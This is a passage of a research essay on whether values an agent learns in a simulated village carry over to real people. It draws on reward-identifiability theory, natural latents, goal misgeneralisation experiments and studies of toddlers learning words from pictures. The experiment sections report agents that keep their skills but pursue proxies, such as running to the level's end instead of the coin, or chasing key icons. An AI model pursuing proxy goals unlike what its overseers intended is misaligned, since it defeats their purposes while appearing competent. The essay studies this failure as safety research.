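Here π(*a*|*s*) is how often the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, λ measures how random its choices are, and γ, a number below 1, is the weight the agent gives to the next step relative to the present one. The observer can choose *v* freely for each state, so a world with 500 states leaves 500 numbers undetermined.

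The ambiguity arises because the agent may choose an action for its immediate reward or for what the action leads to. Suppose the village agent keeps its carts away from the well. It may dislike carts being near the well, or it may expect that a cart parked there will soon hit a child. If the designers change the village so that children never go to the well, the two explanations predict different behaviour. Cao and colleagues prove that the agent's behaviour in two environments is enough to determine its reward function, up to an added constant, if the environments' rules differ enough and the reward function is the same in both. But they note that an observer learns nothing about the reward in a state the agent can never reach, so someone who watches the agent in two villages can't learn what it values in a town that is part of neither.

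Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, cover more kinds of evidence, including comparisons between episodes and the exact total score of each episode. The village agent's position is close to the second case, since it receives scores as well as producing behaviour. They prove that even a learner that knows the exact score of every possible episode has no information about the reward for events it can't reach. Adding observed behaviour doesn't help, because it doesn't provide that information either. In the extreme case, where training and deployment have very different reachable states, they conclude that the learned reward depends mostly on the learning algorithm's *inductive bias*, its built-in tendency to generalise in one way and not another. The preference for short rules is one such bias.

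They also prove that even quite small differences between a simulator and the real world can leave an observer unable to tell how an agent values an action in the real world. Suppose that braking hard in the village stops the cart half the time and makes it skid half the time, and that an observer can tell only that the agent values braking at −1 on average. The agent might value a stop at 0 and a skid at −2, or the reverse. In the town, where the brakes work better and the cart stops nine times out of ten, an agent with the first set of values would value braking at −0.2, and one with the second would value it at −1.8. The result applies when the evidence shows only averages over outcomes, as an agent's choices do, but not when a learner sees a separate score for each outcome.

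Skalse and colleagues assume unlimited data and a finite set of states that the learner can fully observe. Like the other two papers, theirs treats states as separate items, so the reward in one need not be related to the reward in another. This makes the results more pessimistic than they need to be for an agent whose world model describes both squares in the same terms. If the agent values a feature that a village scene and a town scene share, evidence from the village also applies to the town. But the designers then face Goodman's riddle again, because they have to know which shared feature the agent values.

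Asking the agent about the town might solve part of the problem. In the setting that Skalse and colleagues analyse, comparisons between short fragments of experience are more informative than comparisons between whole episodes, because fragments can start in states that the agent would never reach by itself. An agent with language could read a description of an accident in the town's market square and choose between two responses before it had ever been there. If it answered as it would act, its answers would be evidence about its behaviour in the town that its behaviour in the village can't provide.

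### Values defined inside a world model

The results on inverse reinforcement learning assume that the list of states is given. But an agent's values concern the things in its own world model, which differs from its designers' model. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, calls the resulting difficulty the *pointers problem*. His essay *The Pointers Problem* starts from the fact that people mostly value things they infer rather than sense directly, such as a friend's happiness. These inferred quantities are *latent variables* in a person's world model.

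Some latent variables correspond to nothing in the world. Wentworth's example is someone who values the happiness of ghosts. This person wants ghosts to be happy, not just to believe that they are, but if there are no ghosts, an AI has nothing to make happy. By contrast, even a creature with an alien world model could notice that examining one tree gives information about others, because that pattern is in the world. The pointers problem is to find out which things in the world, if any, correspond to the latent variables in a given model, and to define "correspond".

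The village agent's idea of pain could refer to nothing in the simulation but to something real in the town. Suppose the agent explains the baker's cries and limps by assuming that something inside her hurts. If she is a script, nothing in the program fits that description, and for years the agent has been protecting something that wasn't there. When it reaches the town, the same idea fits the man on the pavement. The agent is less likely to make this fortunate mistake if the villagers are simple, because if a collision always causes the same cry, it can predict the cry without assuming that anyone feels anything.

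Another problem arises when an agent replaces its world model. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of a machine that uses a classical model of physics and whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the machine switches to a quantum model in which atoms aren't basic objects, its goal may no longer be well defined. De Blanc calls this an *ontological crisis*, an ontology being the set of things that exist according to a model.

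He proposes matching each state of the new model to the old states it most resembles and giving it their value. Two states resemble each other if they respond to actions in the same way and produce the same observations. More exactly, the agent looks for a translation in each direction that lets either model replace the other with as little loss of accuracy as possible.

He tested this on an agent whose goal is to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor that it believes has four positions. It can detect only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five positions. In the best of ten runs, the program matched the new right-hand end to the old one, so the agent still had the goal of standing there. The program split the new middle position almost equally between the two old inner ones. If the agent had valued one of those inner positions,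 the middle one would have received about half of its value. This could cause the failure of weight described earlier, in which the agent cares about townspeople but less than about villagers.

De Blanc's method might match an injured townsperson to an injured villager, since both cry out when a cart hits them and limp afterwards. But he assumes that the old and new models describe the same reality, and that the agent keeps the same senses and movements. The first assumption holds when the agent learns that its village was software, because it then has a better model of the same village, but not when the agent walks into the town, because a model of the town isn't an improved model of the village. An agent with a single model containing both the server and the town could match states by what is happening on the server, in which case accidents in the town square would be neither good nor bad,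 or by what is happening in front of its camera.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it isn't practical for large models. He offers it as a starting point and suggests studying how humans reinterpret their values when their picture of the world changes.

### Concepts that translate between minds

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when translation between two world models is guaranteed to work. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of their environment but may use completely different latent variables to do so. Alice wants to be sure that anyone who knows Bob's latent variable could work out hers, whatever variable he has chosen. She can be sure of this if and only if hers meets two conditions:

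- *Mediation:* once you know the latent variable, learning about one part of the environment tells you nothing more about the other.
- *Redundancy:* you can work out the latent variable from either part alone.

A latent variable that meets both is a *natural latent*. An example is the temperature of a gas that has settled down in a container. You can estimate the temperature from either of two well-separated portions of the gas, and once you know it, the exact motions of the molecules in one portion don't help you predict those in the other.

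Bob's latent variable must also satisfy mediation, so everything that connects the two parts must pass through it. If Alice can work out her variable from either part alone, both parts contain the information about it, so Bob's variable must contain that information too. The conditions are necessary because Bob could choose a complete record of the first part as his latent variable, which would satisfy mediation. Alice's variable is then computable from his only if it is computable from the first part alone. The same argument applies to the second part.

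The theorem allows for small errors. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of Carol, who flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then flips it 1,000 more times. The second batch nearly always reveals which side was more common in the first, unless the coin is almost fair. On average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty remain. Therefore, anyone who knows the coin's bias can tell which side was more common in the first batch with at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty.

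The theorem gives a useful guarantee for "person" only if the redundancy is strong, which it probably is in ordinary encounters with people. For example, a figure might be equally likely to be a person or a mannequin with motors and a loudspeaker, with the two parts being how it moves and how it sounds. If either part alone identifies people with 99% accuracy, about 0.08 bits of uncertainty remain, and the theorem guarantees translation to within about 0.16 bits, out of 1 bit in total. If the accuracy is only 90%, the bound is 0.94 bits, which is almost no guarantee.

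Mediation is harder to satisfy, because knowing that someone is a person leaves some of their traits connected. An old man, for example, may have both a slow walk and a cracked voice, so the variable would have to include age and much else. The simple distinction between people and other things can still translate, however, because the proof requires redundancy of Alice's variable and mediation of Bob's. If Bob's model includes age and whatever else links a person's walk to their voice, he has enough information to work out whether something is a person.

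Some evidence suggests that minds converge on such categories. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, which suggests that they have already picked out most of the things words could refer to. *Asking without Telling* (2020) describes a way to find categories that a language model has formed without labels. In two early models, BERT and ELMo, one such category was clearly connected to whether a name belonged to a person. Those models were trained on human writing, so the result is only weak evidence about an agent that has only seen villagers.

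Designers most want the agent to have the concept of a being that can be hurt. Whether redundancy holds for that concept depends on what counts as an observation. If a scripted villager and one with a mind could look and sound exactly alike, watching and listening would not reveal which of them can be hurt, and the natural latent would be the outward pattern of cries and limps. An observer who could also inspect nerves, or the program behind a villager, might be able to tell.

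The theorem also requires the two agents to agree in their predictions about the same environment. The designers and the agent can both predict the villagers, so the theorem may help the designers see how the agent's world model represents their concept of a villager. On the first morning in the town, the agent may not predict people as the designers do, in which case the guarantee doesn't yet apply. Even when it applies, it ensures only that the agent's model contains the information. The agent could have a concept that translates perfectly into "person" and still value something else.

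Which concept counts as natural also depends on what the agent compares. If the agent divides the forty villagers into two groups of twenty, either group reveals how people behave when a cart hits them, but also the local dialect, the drawing style and the fact that everyone lives near the well. Wentworth and Lorell prove that a natural latent contains everything that both parts reveal separately. Any natural latent across the two groups would therefore include the dialect and the well, and would be closer to "villager" than to "person".

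If one part is a group of villagers and the other a group of townspeople, those local details drop out because the townspeople don't reveal them, and only what the two groups have in common remains. If the villagers are scripted, that might be little more than an upright shape that talks and cries out, but villagers with minds could share much more with the man on the pavement.

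## Experiments on agents trained in artificial worlds

When several rules fit the same training data, the one a neural network learns depends on its inductive bias, which is hard to predict. To find out which rule an agent has learned, researchers train it in a world where two features always occur together, then move it to a world where they occur separately and see which one it follows. Most of these experiments use small video games with objects such as coins and cheese instead of people.

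### A coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first systematic demonstration in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In the game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left edge of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns points only by touching a coin, which is worth 10. During training the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall. The agent saw only the pixels on the screen. It trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, too many for it to succeed by memorising routes.

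The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than what its designers rewarded.

An agent that runs past coins will touch some of them by accident, so a fair test needs a baseline. In a follow-up study, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent with the same training got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava, not that it was interested in coins. A count of how often the village agent spared pedestrians in the town would need a similar baseline, since an agent that drove slowly because of the cobbles would also spare most of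 them.

Langosco and colleagues also found that the part of their agent that chose its moves had a different goal from the part that estimated how many points were coming. The estimates were highest at the end of the level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. If the moves had followed the estimates, the agent would have stayed at the wall or come back to it. In all 114 trials in which it reached the wall, it went straight through and kept going right. Its moves were tied to that direction, even though its estimates were tied to the wall. The village agent could be split in the same way, with estimates that fall whenever someone gets hurt and driving habits that respond to something else. Designers who inspected only the estimates would then be wrong about what it would do.

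### Yellow gems and red lines

Position can't explain the result of another experiment by the team. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line that appeared at random places in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, excluding those where it had to cross the line to reach the gem. This suggests that the agent had learned to pursue yellow things.

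In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained over 1,000 agents to check this. They noticed that the agent received a shrunken picture, in which lines vanished about half the time and gems only about a fifth of the time. They redrew the objects to remove this difference, and most agents still preferred the yellow gem to a red line. But many agents chose the line when it was green instead of red.

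The explanation lies in how computers store colour. Each point in an image has separate values for red, green and blue, and yellow combines red and green with no blue. An agent can therefore find a yellow line by using only the red values or only the green ones. To an agent that uses the green values, a green line looks just like the line it trained on. An agent that uses the red values can't detect the green line with them, so it goes to the gem. With plain black backgrounds, about half the agents preferred a red line to a green one, and the rest preferred the green. The agents differed only in their random seed, a number that determined their starting settings and the mazes they saw.

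So for many of these agents the target was something like a bright patch in one channel of the image. This is only a partial explanation, because an agent's choice between red and green lines explained about 56% of the variation in its choice between the gem and the red line. But nobody watching the agents in training would have guessed even that much. An agent could still apply such a target in the real world, since cameras record the same three channels, but it would pick out the wrong things. The village agent's alarm might similarly depend on one band of frequencies in the villagers' cries, in which case a kettle whistling in that band could set it off.

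In these mazes, the rule an agent learned depended on the seed, and training didn't always select the most probable of the rules that fit. Among 512 agents that had learned to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. If the designers test one village agent and then train another with the same method, the test results may not apply to the second.

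### Goals acquired in two stages

The village agent would go through at least two stages of learning if its designers kept training it in the town. Brown and Young studied this with 108 agents in small mazes in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Twelve agents learned to reach one object, such as a red cross. The other 96 learned to reach one object and then trained for just as long on another. They tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects, including colours and shapes that the agent had never encountered, and recorded which object it reached first.

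The agents' preferences were surprisingly consistent, although nothing in training had required this. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, like a chess rating, and predicted that the agent would more often choose the object with the higher score. The predictions were correct for about 90% of the pairs not used to calculate the scores. Shape usually mattered more than colour, the reverse of what Langosco and colleagues had found. The two studies used different networks and pictures, so their results don't provide a general rule about shape and colour that could be applied to the village.

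After the second stage, the agent still valued features of the first goal, even those the second goal lacked. If the two goals shared a feature, the second stage made the agent value that feature more, and the agent learned much less about the new features. For example, an agent trained on a blue cross and then a red cross would value crosses more after the second stage, but it would value red less than if the first object had had a different shape.

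Villagers and townspeople both have an upright shape and tend to cry out when hurt. If the village agent learned in the same way, penalties in the town would strengthen its response to those features and teach it little about the others. It might still overlook a man who collapses silently. This is some evidence against Byrnes's advice that designers can mostly forget about an AI's childhood environment. But he had in mind an AI that spends a long time in the real world, and these agents spent no longer on the second goal than on the first.

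### Inside a maze-solving network

In all of these experiments, researchers inferred the agent's goal from its behaviour. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues instead examined the inside of an agent's neural network in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023). Langosco and colleagues had trained the agent to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. When the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner.

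Using three distances measured in each maze, the researchers could predict with 82.4% accuracy whether the agent would go to the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after they controlled for path length, which suggests that seeing cheese nearby activated the goal of reaching it.

The researchers examined 128 channels about halfway through the network, each a grid of numbers corresponding roughly to a map of the maze. Eleven were active wherever the cheese was. To check that the network used these eleven, the researchers replaced their values with values copied from a different maze. The swap changed the agent's most likely move at the fork between cheese and corner in 40% of cases when the cheese was somewhere else in that maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. They also raised just one of the 32,768 numbers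 in the channels, at a position corresponding to a point in the maze with no cheese. The agent often went to that point and ignored the real cheese.

The agent was hard to steer to some parts of the maze, and moving the cheese worked better than editing all eleven channels, so the network probably had other circuits for finding cheese.

This kind of study can separate failures that produce the same behavior. An agent that walks to the corner may have no representation of the cheese, or it may represent the cheese but prioritize the corner. In the village example, the designers could look for a signal that tracks injured villagers and check whether it responds to the man on the pavement. If it doesn't, the failure is probably one of coverage or recognition. If it does and the agent still steps over him, the problem comes later, perhaps because the agent gives him less weight or believes he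 will be unharmed in the next run.

As with a signal for injured villagers, finding the channel does not show what it is about. The researchers would still have to vary the cheese's colour and shape to learn which one the channel responds to, but they could see that response even when the agent's movements didn't change.

### How much variation is enough

A simple remedy for the problem in the coin experiment is to put the coin in other places during training. Langosco and colleagues found that placing it randomly in 2% of levels greatly reduced the problem. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level. Their agent then collected coins anywhere, including near the start, so it had learned a goal that applied well beyond the positions used in training.

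Other cases need more variation in the training levels. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained agents in three grid worlds and varied the share of levels in which the intended goal and a rival goal called for different behavior. When the intended goal was to reach the cheese and the rival was to reach a corner of the maze, agents kept going to the corner until about 10% of levels had the cheese elsewhere. When the rival was to reach a dish that usually held the cheese, separating the two in about 1% of levels was enough for agents to pursue the cheese.

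Rare exceptions may fail to correct the agent because they lower its average score so little. Suppose the best possible score on every level is 1, and the cheese is off its dish in one level out of 1,000. An agent that always goes to the dish loses at most 0.001 points per level on average. Training never reaches a perfect score, so it can easily stop with that flaw in place. The same could happen in the village if the designers staged a scene with a scarecrow once a year.

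Abdel Sadek and colleagues recommend training on the levels where the agent has the most *regret*, meaning the largest gap between its score and the best possible one. A second program searches for these levels and presents them more often. If an agent ignores the cheese, levels with the cheese off the dish produce high regret, so the agent gets many more of those levels. The researchers prove that an idealised version of this method prevents goal misgeneralisation in every level the program can choose. Their strongest version worked even when only one level in 100,000 separated the goals, but it needed the best possible score for each level. With estimated scores, one version did worse than random sampling in the most complicated game.

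This would be a good way for the village designers to find revealing scenes they hadn't thought of. But the program would still be choosing among simulated scenes, and the guarantee would not extend to the market square.

### Domain randomisation

Roboticists already move networks from simulations to the real world, and *domain randomisation* is one of their main methods. They vary features such as textures, lighting and physics so widely in the simulation that a network learns to ignore them. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Tobin, Fong and colleagues trained a network to locate a simple solid, such as a cone or a cube, on a table. Every training image was simulated and deliberately unrealistic. The researchers gave every surface a random colour or pattern, moved the camera and the lights, and added up to ten other objects. The network therefore could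 identify an object only by its size and shape, not its colour.

They then tested the networks on 480 photographs of real objects on a table. The average error was about 1.5 centimetres, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 centimetres on the simulated images. The idea is that if the simulated images vary enough, the real world looks to the network like one more variation. *Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) states the principle more exactly: randomly varying a feature that doesn't affect the correct answer encourages the network to ignore that feature in its predictions.

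The method also works for movement. According to *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021), engineers usually begin by matching the simulator to the physical system as closely as they can, then vary its settings around that starting point. They can give the controller a memory, which helps it adapt to whichever version of the world it is in. Several teams have put controllers trained this way onto physical machines without further training.

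These results give reason to hope that agents can avoid the failure of recognition, in which an agent can't see that its concept applies to a real man. The detectors could also have learned a restricted rule, to find cones only in simulated images, since that rule fitted their training perfectly. They didn't, perhaps because the random textures and lighting left them no reliable sign that an image was simulated, though an agent that understood what a simulation was could find other signs.

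Domain randomisation can rule out one of the three candidates for what the village agent values, the rendered entity, much as a village of giants and foxes would. But the designers can't vary everything, because the agent can learn about an injury only if it shows somehow.

The method can't rule out that the value is about the simulator feature. The baker's health number drops whenever the agent receives a penalty, however she looks. If the agent has worked out that the number exists, randomising appearances makes it stand out, because the drop is the one thing common to every penalty. Nor can the method confirm that the value is about an abstract kind, since "people" and "people in this simulator" refer to the same beings in every variation inside the simulator.

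### Campfires in unfamiliar worlds

Newer agents start with concepts learned from human language and images. In *SIMA 2*, Google DeepMind's SIMA Team (2025) trained a version of the company's Gemini model to act in ten virtual environments, mostly commercial video games. The agent sees the screen and controls a keyboard and mouse, as a human player would, and has no access to the game's stored data. It follows instructions such as "go to the campfire".

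In ASKA, a Viking survival game that it had not trained on, SIMA 2 spotted a campfire in the distance, went over to it and reported that it had found one. Its predecessor, SIMA 1, struggled to apply the same concept to a campfire that looked different. In Minecraft, also new to both agents, SIMA 2 completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories, and SIMA 1 in only two.

The difference probably comes from Gemini. SIMA 1 had learned its language from descriptions of gameplay, while SIMA 2 began with a model that had learned from enormous amounts of human text and images. Gemini still needed training in games, because without it the same model succeeded at only 3.2% of tasks in the training environments. So the agent seems to have learned how to act from the games, and much of what it understands about campfires from human sources. This supports teaching the village agent human language before it meets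 any villagers.

The team also tested SIMA 2 in worlds made by Genie 3, a DeepMind model that generates realistic-looking scenes and updates them as the agent moves. The agent practised in urban scenes, with tasks like finding a lollipop in a sweet shop. Its scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, often rose by 25 points or more. They also rose on most tasks, such as finding a red mushroom, in natural scenes where it had not practised.

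A village generated in this way would have no code that stored the baker's health, so the designers would have to base the penalty on what the agent's camera showed. The SIMA Team did something similar by having Gemini score videos of the agent. With this method the agent can't learn to value a health number, but it could again learn to value whatever raises the judge's score.

SIMA 2's success shows that it can apply the word "campfire" to fires unlike those it trained on, but not that it values campfires, because the goal came from the instruction. Genie 3's scenes are still simulations, however realistic they look. The team describes controlling a real robot as a possible later step.

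### Goals without concepts

The coin and maze experiments show which features of a picture control an agent's movements. Because the same program drew the target in training and in the test, the results cannot establish whether a goal learned from rendered coins extends to real ones.

It is also doubtful whether these agents have concepts that could refer to anything. Langosco and colleagues count an agent as goal-directed if a goal explains its path better than a fixed set of reactions would, but an agent can pass this test without any idea of what it is pursuing. Their networks had no memory and chose each move from the current picture alone. "Move right" might summarise such a network's behaviour well, but it doesn't refer to any object.

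One of their other games shows how little such an agent may understand about its target. The agent earned points by opening chests with keys it collected. In training there were twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to gather all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. The game displayed the keys the agent was carrying as small pictures in the top-right corner of the screen. Sometimes the agent left the remaining chests unopened and spent the rest of the game trying to reach those pictures.

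## Experiments on children, adults and newly hatched chicks

Two-year-olds have many concepts, while networks that chase coins and cheese may have none. Children learn some of these concepts from pictures, and many know the word "giraffe" from a picture book long before they see a giraffe. Psychologists have tested what children take such a word to refer to once they encounter the real thing. The village agent faces much the same transition, but without some of a toddler's advantages, such as a parent who points at the page and a house full of solid objects.

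### Naming a whisk

In *Do Both Pictures and Words Function as Symbols for 18- and 24-Month-Old Children?*, Allen and Carey (2004) taught 20 two-year-olds the word "whisk", which none of them knew, using a black-and-white drawing five centimetres across. Each child heard the word with the drawing at least five times and practised picking the drawing out from other pictures. An experimenter then put the drawing next to a real whisk and asked, "Can you show me a whisk?"

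The children had heard the experimenter call only the drawing a whisk. If they had simply linked the word to the drawing, they should have chosen the drawing, or perhaps both the drawing and the real whisk because they look alike. None chose the drawing alone, nine chose both, and 11 chose only the real whisk.

To check whether toddlers just like solid objects, the researchers taught another 20 two-year-olds the same word and first offered them the drawing alongside an unrelated kitchen gadget. All 17 who gave a clear answer chose the drawing. A third group showed that toddlers also weren't just choosing whatever was new. These children learned the made-up word "ziff" for the real gadget and then saw the gadget next to a picture of it. The picture was now the new item, but no child chose it alone.

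The last experiment repeated the whisk test with fifteen 18-month-olds, ten of whom gave a clear answer. Allen and Carey also report a pilot study with 15 autistic children, whose average age was 8.6 years.

| Children who gave a clear answer | Drawing only | Real whisk only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 two-year-olds | 0 | 11 | 9 |
| 20 more two-year-olds | 1 | 8 | 11 |
| 10 children aged 18 months | 0 | 6 | 4 |
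| 15 autistic children (pilot) | 6 | 2 | 7 |

Among typically developing toddlers, only one in 50 restricted the word to the drawing. This is encouraging evidence about coverage, because it shows that a concept learned entirely from an artificial example can extend to the real thing, and even fit it better.

But Allen and Carey think that the toddlers treated both the word and the drawing as symbols, which stand for something because somebody intends them to. They cite earlier experiments by Dare Baldwin, in which an adult looked into a bucket and said "it's a modi" while an 18-month-old was playing with an unfamiliar toy. The children checked where she was looking and took "modi" to name the thing in the bucket, not the toy in their hands. A child who does this is working out what a speaker means. The toddlers could use a speaker's intentions in this way, but in the village nobody points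 at the baker and means a real person by it unless the designers have arranged this.

Allen and Carey also consider a simpler explanation, that toddlers have noticed that words usually go with objects and expect a new word to do the same. They doubt it because of Baldwin's results. Even if it were right, this explanation wouldn't help the village agent, because it also depends on having lived among solid objects. The agent has encountered only rendered ones, so the regularities it has learned all hold inside the simulation.

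The control trials suggest another limit. In each one, the researchers asked the children for a familiar thing and offered a solid object and its picture. Two of the solid objects, a stuffed dog and a toy car, were themselves imitations, and the children chose these as readily as they chose a real spoon or button. Since no trial paired a stuffed dog with a living one, the children may have preferred solid things to flat ones without caring much whether the solid thing was genuine.

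### Why a plain drawing may work better than a photograph

The result was weaker when researchers made the lesson more natural. In *Toddlers' referential understanding of pictures* (2009), Ganea, Preissler and colleagues read toddlers a picture book with large colour photographs and taught them to call one unfamiliar object a "blicket". They then offered each child the photograph and the real object. Most children still included the real object in their answer, but they no longer preferred it. Of 31 children aged 18 to 24 months, 8 chose the photograph alone, compared with 1 of 50 in the whisk experiments.

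The team also tested 15-month-olds. A third of them chose a solid object even when it was the wrong one, so their answers couldn't be used to judge how they understood the word. Three quarters of the rest included the real blicket.

Changing only the object's colour could produce something like a failure of recognition in the younger children. If the photograph showed a white blicket and the real one was blue, 18-month-olds were more likely to choose the photograph alone. When they had to choose between two solid objects, neither they nor the 15-month-olds reliably picked the blue blicket, whereas the two-year-olds did so 86% of the time.

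This is puzzling, because the drawing looked much less like a whisk than the photograph looked like a blicket. Ganea and colleagues suggest that the drawing's crudeness may have helped. A few lines on a small card are obviously not a whisk, so the child looks for something else the word could name, whereas a detailed photograph seems good enough to be the thing named. They offer this as a hypothesis, since the two studies also taught the word differently.

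Even if the hypothesis is right, designers might not get the agent to look beyond the villagers by making them crude. A toddler can tell that a drawing is a poor sort of object because she knows better ones, but the agent has never seen anything more solid than the villagers.

Ganea and colleagues also ask how little a child would need to understand to give these answers. On the simplest account, she links the word to a certain look and applies it to anything similar. This explains why colour matters, but not why so many children rejected the drawing of the whisk. On a richer account, she takes the word to refer to a kind of thing, and the picture only shows her what that kind looks like. On the richest account, she also understands that the picture is a symbol of something real. The team tentatively favours this last account, but knows of no decisive evidence for it over the middle one.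 If the middle account is enough, an agent would need only human words and the ability to recognise resemblance. It wouldn't have to realise that the villagers were pictures of anyone.

### The same lesson with a different result

In the pilot study, autistic children had the same lesson as the toddlers, but 6 of the 15 chose only the drawing. *Associative learning of pictures and words by low-functioning children with autism* (Preissler, 2008) found the same tendency in a full study that compared autistic children with typically developing children who understood about as many words. The autistic children tended to link the new word with the picture instead of the object. According to Ganea and colleagues, they chose the picture alone more than half the time.

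Two groups of children can therefore see the same drawing and hear the same word but form different ideas of what the word names. The difference must come from what the children bring to the lesson, which is their equivalent of a network's inductive bias.

Previous experience may partly explain the children's choices. Seven children in the pilot study used a communication system in which a child hands over a picture card to ask for something. Four of them chose only the drawing, compared with two of the eight who didn't use the system. These numbers are too small to establish much, but the pattern makes sense, because a child who uses such cards every day is used to getting things by handing over a picture.

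Hartley and Allen (2015), in *Symbolic understanding of pictures in low-functioning children with autism*, looked for ways to help by teaching words with pictures ranging from black-and-white drawings to colour photographs. Their autistic participants generally applied the words to the pictures, but chose the real object more often as the pictures became more realistic. This is the opposite of what Ganea and colleagues suspected about typical toddlers. Perhaps realism helps a learner who connects pictures to objects by resemblance, but matters less to, or even hinders, one who considers what the speaker means. An agent without language can rely only on resemblance, so its designers should probably make the villagers realistic.

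In *Do iPads promote symbolic understanding and word learning in children with autism?*, Allen, Hartley and Cain (2015) found that variety also helped when they taught new words to 16 boys who spoke little or not at all. The boys sometimes saw four identical photographs of an object and sometimes four photographs of it in different colours. They applied the word to the real object more often after seeing the varied photographs, but were no better at applying it to an object in a colour they hadn't seen. It made no difference whether the photographs were in a book or on a tablet. Engineers who randomise colours in a simulator rely on a similar effect, but use thousands of variations instead of four.

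Even when autistic children extend a word beyond its picture, they may follow an unexpected feature. *iPads and the Use of "Apps" by Children with Autism Spectrum Disorder* describes an experiment in which typically developing children applied new names only to objects of the right shape, while autistic children often applied them to objects that matched in either shape or colour. Agents trained to find yellow lines in a maze similarly varied in whether they followed shape or colour.

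More recent studies cast doubt on whether autism itself explains the difference. In *Symbolic Understanding and Word–Picture–Referent Mapping from iPads in Autism Spectrum Condition*, Wainwright, Allen and Cain (2020) compared 48 autistic children with 48 typically developing children who had similar vocabularies. They found no significant difference between the groups, but they used coloured images, which help, and included no non-verbal children. In *Investigating the relationship between language and picture understanding in children with autism*, Hartley, Trainer and Allen matched 20 autistic and 20 typically developing children on both how well they spoke and how much they understood. The two groups were equally good at finding the object shown in a line drawing. The researchers suggest that early difficulties with pictures may shrink as children learn to speak.

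Language also matters for typically developing children. Tara Callaghan showed children a drawing and asked them to find the object in it. Children aged two and a half could do this when choosing between a cat and a dog, but not between two different cats, while three-year-olds could do both. The word "cat" helps only when one of the objects isn't a cat, so the younger children were apparently using the word to match the drawing to the object. These findings add a practical reason to teach the village agent human language, since a word may help a learner connect things that look different.

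### Toys in rooms and models of rooms

A child may know that a picture shows a real kind of thing and still be unable to use the picture to learn about a particular thing. In 1987 the developmental psychologist Judy DeLoache tested this with a hiding game, using a scale model of a room with miniature furniture in the same places. The child watched her hide a tiny toy in the model, for instance behind the little couch, and then went to the real room next door to look for a larger toy hidden in the matching place.

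As the Los Angeles Times reported in *Game Gives Clues to When Children Achieve Concept*, she tested two groups of 16 children and found a sudden change between 30 and 36 months of age. Many later studies found the same. Three-year-olds typically go straight to the toy in 75% to 90% of trials, while children only six months younger do so in 15% to 20%. The younger children can pass versions of the game that require just as much memory, so they don't fail simply because they've forgotten where the little toy is.

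In *Dual Representation and Young Children's Use of Scale Models*, DeLoache (2000) argues that children fail because they have to think of the model in two ways at once, as an interesting object and as a symbol of the room. If she is right, making the model less interesting should help. Children of two and a half did better when she put it behind a window, where they couldn't touch it, and three-year-olds did worse after she let them play with it. Toddlers are clearly interested in the model as an object, since some who came into the laboratory tried to sit on its tiny chair, according to Scientific American's *Mindful of Symbols*.

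DeLoache and two colleagues then removed the need for a symbol. In *The Credible Shrinking Room* (1997), they persuaded children of two and a half that a machine could shrink a room. The children saw a toy hidden in the full-sized room, waited outside while the machine supposedly shrank it, and came back to find the model in its place. A child who believed this thought the model was the room itself. These children found the toy far more often than children of the same age who had to treat the model as a symbol.

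The village agent doesn't need to treat the village as a map of the town, so it could avoid the difficulty that two-year-olds have in the standard game. If it mistook the town for the village in a new form, with taller houses and wetter coats, it might carry over everything it had learned, including its care. The man on the pavement would then benefit from the agent's mistake about where it was.

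But the agent would carry over too much from the simulation. The experimenters had made sure that the toy was in the same place after the "shrinking", so whatever the children remembered was correct. The agent remembers that crushed feet heal in a week, which isn't true of real feet. Even older children find it hard to tell which facts stay true after a change. Scientific American describes work by John Flavell, who found that many children under four think popcorn will fall out of a picture of a bowl if somebody turns the picture upside down.

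The hiding game also tests something narrower than coverage, which is whether a child can find a toy by using the model as information about one room at one moment. Picking the real whisk only requires her to understand what kind of thing the drawing shows. Allen and Carey use this difference to explain why toddlers pass the whisk test at 18 months but can't reliably use a photograph of a room to find a toy until 30 months. "Person" and "injury" are kinds, so the whisk test is the closer parallel for the agent's value. The hiding game is more relevant to what the agent believes about the town.

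In both tests, the children already knew the real world when they met the stand-in. In the early 1960s, Julian Hochberg and Virginia Brooks reported a more extreme case, a child whom they had kept away from pictures almost entirely until he was 19 months old. When he was then shown some, he had no trouble naming the objects in them. This suggests that people can recognise a depicted object without any practice with pictures, at least if they already know the solid one. An agent from a simulation would have to do the reverse and recognise real things after learning only from simulated ones.

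### Chicks that grow up with screens

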